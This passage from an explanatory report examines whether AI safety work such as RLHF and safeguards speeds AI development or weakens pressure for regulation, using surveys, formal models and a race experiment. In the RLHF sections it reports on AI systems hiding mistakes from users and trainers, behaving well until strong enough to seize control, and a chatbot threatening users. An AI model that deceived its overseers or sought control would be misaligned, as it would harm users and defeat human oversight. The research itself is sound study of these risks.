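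These experiments are the strongest support here for the claim that safety techniques weaken pressure to limit AI, because they include officials and activists, who do much to turn concern into law. But a voluntary programme to pollute less is a form of restraint. A company gives up less by adopting an AI safeguard that lets it release a model sooner, so activists might respond less favourably to the safeguard.

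The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part, and in a 2017 working paper Malhotra and colleagues had reported it only when nearly all companies did. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so they could reach near-complete participation more easily than thousands of polluters could. But one large developer that refused to join might spoil the effect for all of them.

In two other studies, announcements that companies had changed their practices increased some people's support for laws requiring the same changes, depending on their politics. The announcements may draw attention to a problem that people had not thought needed a law. The possibility of self-regulation may also affect timing. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a formal model of activists, companies and regulators, concludes that it saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

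### Experiments on reassurance about AI

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures people's support for regulation or a pause after they learn about AI safeguards or a company's safety promises. A few surveys test something similar.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and believing that its largest model has subjective experience. Some learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the model less likely, and others learned that it had none. Without safeguards, 21% of the public supported the AI project and 60% opposed it. With them, 48% supported it and 30% opposed it.

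That is a large difference, but the safeguards protected the AI rather than people, and the question was about a company's project rather than a law. Part of the difference may also have come from alarm among those who learned that safeguards were missing, which a real announcement rarely mentions.

Reassurance about a different harm did reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. However, these messages told people that AI may help the environment, which is different from telling them that engineers have controlled a danger.

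The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters about banning a local data centre (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. As with the nudge, offering a milder option reduced support for a stricter one. But the safeguards were mandatory, so these voters were exchanging one legal limit for another. The institute also found that voters preferred required reviews of AI models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, so a company's promise might not have had the same effect.

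Surveys differ on whether people who trust the companies developing AI are less likely to support limits on it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a 2023 American survey, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The results may differ because someone who trusts the companies can oppose a pause but accept rules that let development continue. Neither survey can show that reassurance changes people's minds, since liking AI may lead people both to trust its makers and to oppose restrictions. Many people also distrust the rules that companies propose. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*,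 only 9% thought the industry's proposed regulations served mainly to protect the public.

### An experiment to test the pressure claim

People who hear about a safeguard usually learn both that a danger exists and that someone has reduced it. An experiment has to separate these two messages. The table shows a design with five randomly assigned groups and invented results.

| What the group reads | Support for a pause |
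|---|---|
| A text of the same length on an unrelated subject | 50% |
| A new AI model could help criminals break into computer systems | 62% |
| The same danger, and the developer has built a filter against it | 57% |
| The same danger, and every leading developer has such a filter | 52% |
| The same danger and one developer's filter, with a plain account of how attackers still get past it | 61% |

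In this example, a company's announcement of its filter raises support for a pause by 7 points among people who had not known about the danger. But hearing about the filter as well as the danger leaves support 5 points lower than hearing about the danger alone. The claim that safety techniques weaken pressure for limits would then be true, even though the announcement increased pressure overall.

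Such an experiment needs a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support a pause in the two groups. Detecting a difference between 62% and 57% support takes about 1,500 people per group, or 7,500 in all. The public groups in the experiment on AI with subjective experience had about 260 people each, enough to detect a very large effect but not a five-point difference.

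Researchers would need to ask about a pause, mandatory safeguards and government licensing separately, because people may shift their support from one to another. They could also let participants give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for limits, as a check on stated opinions. A second survey some months later, after half of the participants had read that the filter failed, would show whether lost support comes back. The study should also include AI company staff and legislators' aides, since a small change in their views may affect decisions more than a large change among voters.

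## Training from human feedback and the dispute over whether safety work speeds AI up, 2017 to 2025

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main example of a safety technique that may have sped up scaling by improving AI products. Researchers developed it partly to solve an alignment problem, and OpenAI then used it to turn a language model that often ignored instructions into a popular product. Safety researchers still disagree about how much sooner this work brought more dangerous systems.

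### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, so somebody has to define the reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which a suitable reward is hard to write down. A system trained on a crude substitute may score well without doing what people wanted, and the researchers linked this to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. From the start, they also wanted to make reinforcement learning more useful, and they expected a solution to "greatly expand the possible impact" of the method.

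Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices:

chance that a person prefers A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. If people choose A more often than that, training moves the scores further apart. The system then practises using the reward model's scores in place of a person's judgments. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of their feedback, without anyone having to demonstrate a backflip or define one.

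The reward model learns what people prefer when they look at a result, which may differ from what is true or safe.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, and that is a different skill from following instructions. When researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI retrained it in three steps:

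1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the language model towards answers with higher scores.

OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT. On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

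The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. RLHF had made the model more likely to follow instructions, so it was both more useful and easier to misuse.

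For the largest model, this training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point a better investment than training larger models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out.

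In the binding-constraint formula, RLHF therefore mainly raised D, the amount of scaling that customers want. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reports that InstructGPT handled about half of the traffic on OpenAI's paid service before the company made it the default in January 2022. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "from a simple market perspective" the more aligned models were doing much better. Fortune (2022) likewise reported that customers who had tested InstructGPT much preferred it. These reports show that existing customers switched models, but not how many new customers RLHF brought in.

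OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, having trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, but on conversations. The day before the launch, the company presented it to a reporter as an incremental update, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). By the end of January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that no consumer application had ever grown so fast. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) notes that TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. Demand often overloaded ChatGPT's servers, so computing capacity became a limit.

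RLHF may also have raised R, the amount of scaling whose risk a developer will accept. When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) named RLHF among the safety measures behind the release and credited it with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers. The main factual question in the dispute that followed is how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, since the product was also free, had a simple chat window and used a newer underlying model than GPT-3.

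### Estimates of how much RLHF hastened progress

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until 2020. In 2023 he defended that work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good.

Christiano had never expected simple RLHF to be enough. People cannot easily judge the consequences of everything an AI system does, and a system might behave well until it is strong enough to take control, then do so too suddenly for anyone to correct it. But many proposals for dealing with these dangers, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also train a model on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical. He argued that somebody had to make the basic version work before anyone could study its failures or build something better.

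He gave three reasons for thinking that RLHF had not sped AI up by much. RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitating good answers (the first of OpenAI's three steps) worked nearly as well. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. And if nobody had developed it, people would have underestimated what their models could do, invested less, and then caught up abruptly once they saw their mistake. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would make voters resist new ones.

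Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with safety researchers, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. If progress simply kept pace with investment, that much extra for one year would be worth one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week for a single year's increase, and said the result would depend partly on diminishing returns and on the importance of skilled people. Habryka thought that this money would be three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go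 directly towards highly general systems. Their estimates of the total effect were:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

If at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. All of these numbers are guesses, and none is based on a comparison with a similar product trained without RLHF. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because even the largest estimate is a few months. Both men were estimating how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, but Habryka worried at least as much that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race and made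 regulation harder.

Some evidence bears on whether imitation would have worked as well. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model trained only to imitate good answers, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time. That seems to count against Christiano's claim, but a preference rate does not measure how much better the answers are, since people would also choose a slightly better answer most of the time. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which outsiders guessed had not been trained with RLHF, threatened and insulted users. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot would not be commercially viable without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

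Christiano also thought the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka objected that the team's leader, John Schulman, was himself concerned about safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was speeding up commercialisation. If so, safety researchers had more influence over the pace than Christiano suggested.

Christiano also believed that most useful safety research would come once researchers could work with systems close to being dangerous. An analysis of 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, classified by an AI model, offers limited support for this. Only 2.7% depended on a frontier model for their main result, but more capable models substantially helped another third. The share that did not need such help fell from 88% before 2023 to about 61% in 2023, possibly because RLHF and similar training had given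 researchers chatbots to study. RLHF therefore probably helped safety research as well as sales.

### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, extended this criticism beyond RLHF. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, as when a chatbot insults customers. They are unlikely to deploy a model, or allow others to, while such a problem seems unsolved. An illegible problem, such as a chatbot giving subtly bad advice on questions nobody can check, is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy the model anyway.

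Dai argued that solving highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may make one more likely. Solving them removes the reason to hold back, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. In Dai's view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Research on a problem can also go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it, if other problems are still hidden. Dai urged organisations to notice when this happens and change direction.

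In a simplified example of the argument, with invented dates, researchers would normally solve a legible problem in year 6 and an illegible one in year 8.

| What researchers do | When leaders deploy | Legible problem at deployment | Illegible problem at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Year 6, once they see no open problem | Solved | 2 years from a solution |
| Solve the legible problem by year 4 | Year 4, once they see no open problem | Solved | 4 years from a solution |
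| Make the illegible problem legible | Year 8, once they see no open problem | Solved | Solved |
| Nothing extra | Year 5, whatever problems are open | 1 year from a solution | 3 years from a solution |
| Solve the legible problem by year 4 | Year 5, whatever problems are open | Solved | 3 years from a solution |

If leaders wait to deploy until they see no open problem, solving the legible problem faster brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible one. If they deploy in year 5 regardless, the same work makes deployment safer without either drawback. Dai's argument therefore holds only if the scaling claim is true, at least for the problem in question.

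OpenAI's early releases suggest that leaders often do not wait. The company made InstructGPT its default model while stating that it still produced toxic text and made up facts, and launched ChatGPT with a warning that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. OpenAI evidently considered these problems tolerable. Anthropic did hold back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, so Dai's assumption seems to fit severe dangers better than mild ones. Even then, a company may stop waiting if a rival is about to release a similar model. Policies that tie scaling to safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, make some of the waiting explicit, but only for the dangers they cover.

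Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, chooses his projects with such a race in mind. He imagines a company that is close to deploying an AI system able to transform society, with less careful rivals not far behind, and asks what technical research could do now to improve that company's safety plan. If a solution to a known problem were ready, a company under that pressure could use it to reduce the danger without changing when it deploys the system.

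The effect on scaling also depends on which techniques companies adopt. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers align it, and warn that companies may not adopt a technique with a high tax. Companies will most readily adopt techniques that improve the product, which are also the most likely to speed up scaling. Perhaps only the more cautious companies will use a technique with a high tax, and they may then fall behind the others. Dai's argument covers techniques that improve the product but not those with a high tax.

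Dai saw Christiano's defence of RLHF as a possible counterargument to his own position, because researchers may have to work on a legible problem first, such as aligning today's models, to gain the skills they need for a less legible one, such as aligning systems too capable for people to judge. Dai questioned how strong this dependence is and asked whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. He also agreed with a commenter that the most important illegible problem may be leaders' habit of considering only the problems they can see.

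John Wentworth, another safety researcher, worried that progress on legible problems often makes illegible problems worse, which concerned him more than the risk of false confidence. His main example was RLHF, which rewards answers that look good to people. It can therefore remove visible mistakes and leave or even encourage the ones that people miss. OpenAI saw a mild form of this. ChatGPT was often too wordy because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. InstructGPT hedged too much, probably because the contractors had instructions to reward humility. Users can notice wordiness and hedging, but the same process could teach a model to hide mistakes from both users and trainers.

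If Wentworth is right, RLHF can do harm even without leading any company to deploy a model sooner. Christiano had already answered a similar worry by arguing that RLHF gives researchers more realistic examples of deception to study, since they can still train models without it, or train one with weak human judges and have stronger judges check the results. That helps only if somebody runs these experiments and the stronger judges can see what the weaker ones missed.

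Wentworth was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid an improvement because others will react badly to it. Dai pointed out that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same structure, since a more capable model does harm only if somebody deploys it before it is safe. Wentworth thought that building a dangerous system causes the harm more directly. If he is right, safety researchers bear less responsibility for a hasty release than the company that makes it, though their work might still cause the release to happen sooner.

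### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general argument in *AI Safety*, about almost any kind of safety measure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will take her higher but will not stop her from falling. If she falls now she will break a few bones, but from higher up she may die. They conclude that it would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though chalk is a safety device.

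Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) published an argument in the journal *Philosophical Studies* that concludes we should not provide AI safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They accept safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time. They offer the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to decide which premise to reject.

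The third premise resembles the scaling claim but does not depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest at one point that a safety measure might attract money and speed up development. But even if AI became more capable at its usual pace, a measure that only postponed the first failure would mean that the failure involved a more powerful system. Evidence that chips or money set the pace of scaling would therefore not refute the premise.

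They discuss three ways to resist the argument. The first, which they call Optimism, denies that failure is certain. For this to hold, protection would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. Every safety measure relies on fallible people and equipment. Causing damage doesn't require the precise control that near-perfect safety does. And even if AI helps build the protection and keeps it roughly level with the danger, chance variations will sometimes put the danger ahead.

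Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 1% chance a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a century and almost 100% over a thousand years. If the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the cumulative chance never exceeds about 19%. Human fallibility may keep the yearly chance above some minimum, which would make failure certain eventually. But that failure might be thousands of years away, and Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate the minimum.

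The second reply, Holism, concerns what happens beyond the first failure. People may learn from it, the benefits of AI may outweigh it, or worse disasters may be unavoidable anyway, in which case preventing the smaller ones is still worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues answer that lessons may spread too slowly, that the long-term benefits are highly speculative, and that nobody can be sure a final disaster is unavoidable. They classify Holism as an attack on the third premise, but their examples fit the second premise better because they show that a larger first failure need not mean a worse world overall.

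The third reply is mitigation, which means accepting that failure will come and trying to limit the damage. They answer that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, and that some harm, such as death, is permanent. They add that mitigation can make the time of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of a system's power, a failure certain to happen at power 5 causes 25 units of damage. A failure equally likely to happen at power 3 or power 7 causes an average of (9 + 49) ÷ 2, or 29 units, although the average power is the same.

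They concede that handles bolted to the rock face would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab to slow herself if she did. Climbing with handles could be a good idea even if she went higher. Many AI safety techniques may be more like handles than chalk. Monitoring, for example, can prevent an attack and also help engineers stop one that has begun. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also compares AI development to a climb, but in its model, safety knowledge makes every later system less hazardous.

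### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose again that the harm from a failure equals the square of the system's power. Without a safety measure, the system is certain to fail at power 4, causing 16 units of harm. With the measure, any failure happens at power 6 and causes 36 units.

| Effect of the measure | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No measure, failure certain | 16 |
| Failure comes later but is still certain | 36 |
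| The chance of failure falls to 50% | 18 |
| The chance of failure falls to 40% | 14.4 |
| The chance falls to 70%, and the measure also prevents 40% of the damage | 15.1 |

The measure does harm if failure remains certain, but helps if it cuts the chance of failure below 16 ÷ 36, or about 44%. If the chance started at 50%, the measure has to cut it below about 22% to help. A measure that makes failure only slightly less likely can therefore do harm, even when failure is not certain. In the last row, as with the handles, neither the lower chance nor the smaller damage would be enough alone, but together they just make the measure worthwhile.

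This calculation counts only one failure, but people often resume a dangerous activity after an accident, as the oil industry did within a year of the Deepwater Horizon spill. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, so the climber should never get chalk. But the harm from repeated failures adds up. If a small failure does 16 units of harm and a large one does 36, two small failures do less harm than one large one, but three do more. Withholding the measure is then worse if it leads to three or more small failures instead of one large one. Withholding it could still be better if a small failure persuaded people to stop for good.

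In *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper related to the published debate on certain failure, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive very powerful AI. One possibility is that people succeed in aligning it with human values, in which case failure would not be certain. A critic defended that possibility in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's response focused on three challenges, including the likelihood that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

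A reader who had only skimmed *AI Safety* objected online that it overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or halt to development. A pause stops the climber from going higher, so the third premise doesn't apply unless the pause allows a higher climb later. But Cappelen and colleagues don't reject restraint. They say their argument could lead to a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, depending on how seriously people take it.

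## Formal models of developers who respond to greater safety, 2023 to 2026

Safety work may do harm by making a dangerous system just safe enough for its developer to release. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley. A developer withholds a badly aligned system because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. It releases a very well aligned system, which leaves society mostly safe. It also releases a system in between if the risk is low enough for the developer, even though that risk is too high for everyone else.

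The valley exists because the developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer gains 10 units if a release goes well and loses 20 if it ends in catastrophe, while society as a whole gains 15 or loses 500. The developer will release the system once the chance of catastrophe is below 33%, but society gains on average only if the chance is below about 3%. Alignment work that lowers the chance from 50% to 20% therefore leads the developer to release a system with an expected loss to society of 88 units. Further work that lowers it to 2% makes the release worthwhile for society as well.

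The same thing can happen when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model, even if it estimates the risk accurately. Guest and colleagues treat mistaken confidence as a separate problem, and one of their examples bears on whether safety techniques weaken pressure to limit scaling. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot less hostile in early 2023. They suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the chatbot's behavior made more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm. RLHF might not have worked as well on more capable systems, so fixing the chatbot with it could have given people false reassurance.

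Guest and colleagues still expect support for alignment work to be highly beneficial if governments and funders take precautions. To counter the valley, they recommend a licensing system that lets a regulator block any release riskier than society will accept. They also want security strong enough to stop a reckless group from stealing a model and releasing it.

### One developer choosing how far to go

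In the dangerous valley, a developer either releases a system or keeps it back. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell worked out what happens when a single developer can also choose how far to go. In this model, C is how capable and widely used the system is, in units of benefit to the developer, and S is the amount of safety work that other people have done. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, which counts as 0 for the developer, or turns out to be safe:

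chance of survival = e^(−C ÷ S)

expected benefit = e^(−C ÷ S) × (C + k)

Here k is the value that the developer puts on life without AI, compared with the catastrophe. Raising C makes survival less likely but more rewarding. One small step up in C increases the reward by a proportion of 1 ÷ (C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1 ÷ S. The developer gains by going further until the two proportions are equal, which happens when:

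C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even a little capability costs more in risk than it brings, so the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. If S is larger than k, putting the developer's choice back into the first formula gives:

chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k ÷ S))

When k is positive, this chance falls as S rises, so safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with C capped at 3.

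| Safety work (S) | C chosen, no cap | Survival, no cap | C chosen, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

If the developer had kept C at 1 when S doubled from 2 to 4, survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. It fell to 0.47 because the developer tripled C. A simple measure of risk compensation is:

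share offset = (risk after the response − risk with no response) ÷ (risk before − risk with no response)

For this step the share is about 180%, so the response cancels the whole benefit and adds most of it again as extra risk.

Trammell compares safety work to a price cut because doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk. The developer responds by choosing more capability, and how much more depends on k. A developer with k = 0 thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe and always chooses a 37% chance of survival, so the added capability fully offsets the safety work. With a negative k, safety work makes survival more likely. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical. Such a developer prefers life without AI to the catastrophe, so it holds back at first, and safety work then gives it a reason to stop holding back.

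### What the cap means

The cap is the most that the developer could gain at a given time even if nothing were dangerous. For an AI company, money, chips and customer demand would set the cap, as in the binding-constraint formula. Once the developer reaches the cap, it gains nothing by taking more risk, so more safety work makes survival more likely. With the cap at 3, the chance of survival therefore falls until S reaches 4 and then rises.

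Aircraft followed roughly this path. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. After planes became safe enough for wide use, further work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers gain little from a recklessly flown plane. Racing drivers also seem to respond more to protection than ordinary motorists do, and Trammell thinks this is largely because they gain more from extra risk. In practice the change would be gradual, with some compensation even close to the cap.

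Trammell did not claim to know whether the effect is large for AI. The model leaves out the developer's own safety work, which safety work done by others might displace. In the model, developers also respond immediately, whereas in practice they need time, and the risk is lower until they respond. Partly for that reason, Trammell expects developers to offset only part of the added safety in most real cases.

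False confidence lowers survival but does not change the direction of the effect. A developer that believes S is twice its real value chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, S = 4 and no cap, it would set C at 7 instead of 3, which would lower survival from 0.47 to 0.17.

One reader objected that the model applies only if developers are holding back a lot because of danger, and saw no sign that they were. If companies always go as fast as they can, safety work has no restraint to remove and is purely good. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time but expected more once systems offered enormous benefits at a serious risk. Anthropic's temporary restraint with Claude Mythos Preview fits that expectation. The reader also argued that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, which makes it less likely that the one developer who underestimates the danger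 will press ahead. A model with a single developer cannot include this benefit.

If Trammell is right, the best safety work protects systems that companies were going to release anyway and does less for the more capable ones they are holding back. Wei Dai would choose problems by whether leaders can see them, whereas this advice depends on the capability level at which a solution helps. The two criteria can conflict, because a hidden flaw may matter only in the most capable systems. Trammell also suggests combining safety work with a legal limit on C.

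### Competition between developers

A developer with rivals has another reason to convert protection into speed, since it may win the market. The political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues have studied this with models of a trade-off between safety and performance. In the version by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between the two:

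performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with it. A larger θ makes a more powerful system harder to keep safe. Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 is an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version, if any developer causes a disaster, none of them gets the prize.

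Cheaper chips can make this race more dangerous or less. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price cut leads every developer to quadruple both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, a developer's safety falls from 4 to 2.8, and its chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80% to 74%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 85%. A small subsidy to one developer can also increase the danger, but a very large one reduces it, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety.

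Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, says a safety breakthrough would let every developer keep the same performance and be safer. But each could also accept more risk to get ahead, and competition between them may cancel the whole benefit. If developers are already at a performance boundary, where any further improvement would cost too much, a safety gain always lowers the risk, as it does at Trammell's cap. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already going as fast as they can.

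In this model a safety gain can raise total risk, but the group considers that very unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and a particular formula would have to determine who wins. Trammell's model also makes the first assumption, since doubling S always lets the developer double C at the same risk. A real technique, such as a filter that protects today's model, may fail on a much stronger model, and a developer that knows this has less reason to build the stronger model sooner.

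Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the offset. Three equal companies go through a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. Each spends half of its computing power on making models more capable and 5% on safety. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan adds up the monthly risks, so that a total of 1.39 corresponds to that 75%. A company accepts one more month of delay only if it takes at least this much off the total:

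N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly loss from waiting (0.25%), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). For three companies, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a rule set the same pace for all of them, the figure would be 0.25%, because delay would no longer change who wins and the common pace would reflect the whole risk. Gan chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the formula offers a possible explanation for such a race but is not evidence that one is happening.

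In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their pace. But waiting another month would then remove slightly less risk, so the companies speed up, and the chance falls only to 66%. This offsets about 26% of the benefit. For the larger improvements Gan tried, the companies offset between 26% and 34%. Stock-car drivers offset a similar share, although the match may be a coincidence because Gan's inputs are only illustrative.

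Restraint has a much larger effect in this model. If all three companies kept to a pace that suited them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the chance would still be 57%. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, the chance would be 54%. These results depend on the assumed 75% and on perfect enforcement, and the model includes no foreign rivals.

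### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to how often the winner had played Unsafe, reaching its maximum if they had always done so.

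| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices | Approximate average risk if a player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |

The last column is the product of the first two. When the maximum risk fell from 90% to 60%, players did not play Unsafe more often, so they kept the whole benefit. They could have cancelled it by playing Unsafe about 85% of the time. When the maximum fell to 10%, they played Unsafe somewhat more often but offset only about 2% of the benefit. They could not have offset much more, because always playing Unsafe would have carried only a 10% risk. Real developers can respond to a safety gain by building something far more powerful, which this game did not allow.

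The higher figure in the 10% group may have another cause. The researchers had planned to compare only 60% and 90%, and added the 10% group months later. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. Adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

A rival's behaviour predicted players' choices better than the level of risk did. In one of the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the statistical method they had registered in advance found a weaker link with the rival's last move. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe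 would hurt others too. Even so, the result suggests that a company may respond more to a competitor's release than to an improvement in its own safeguards.

### Limits that buy time for safety

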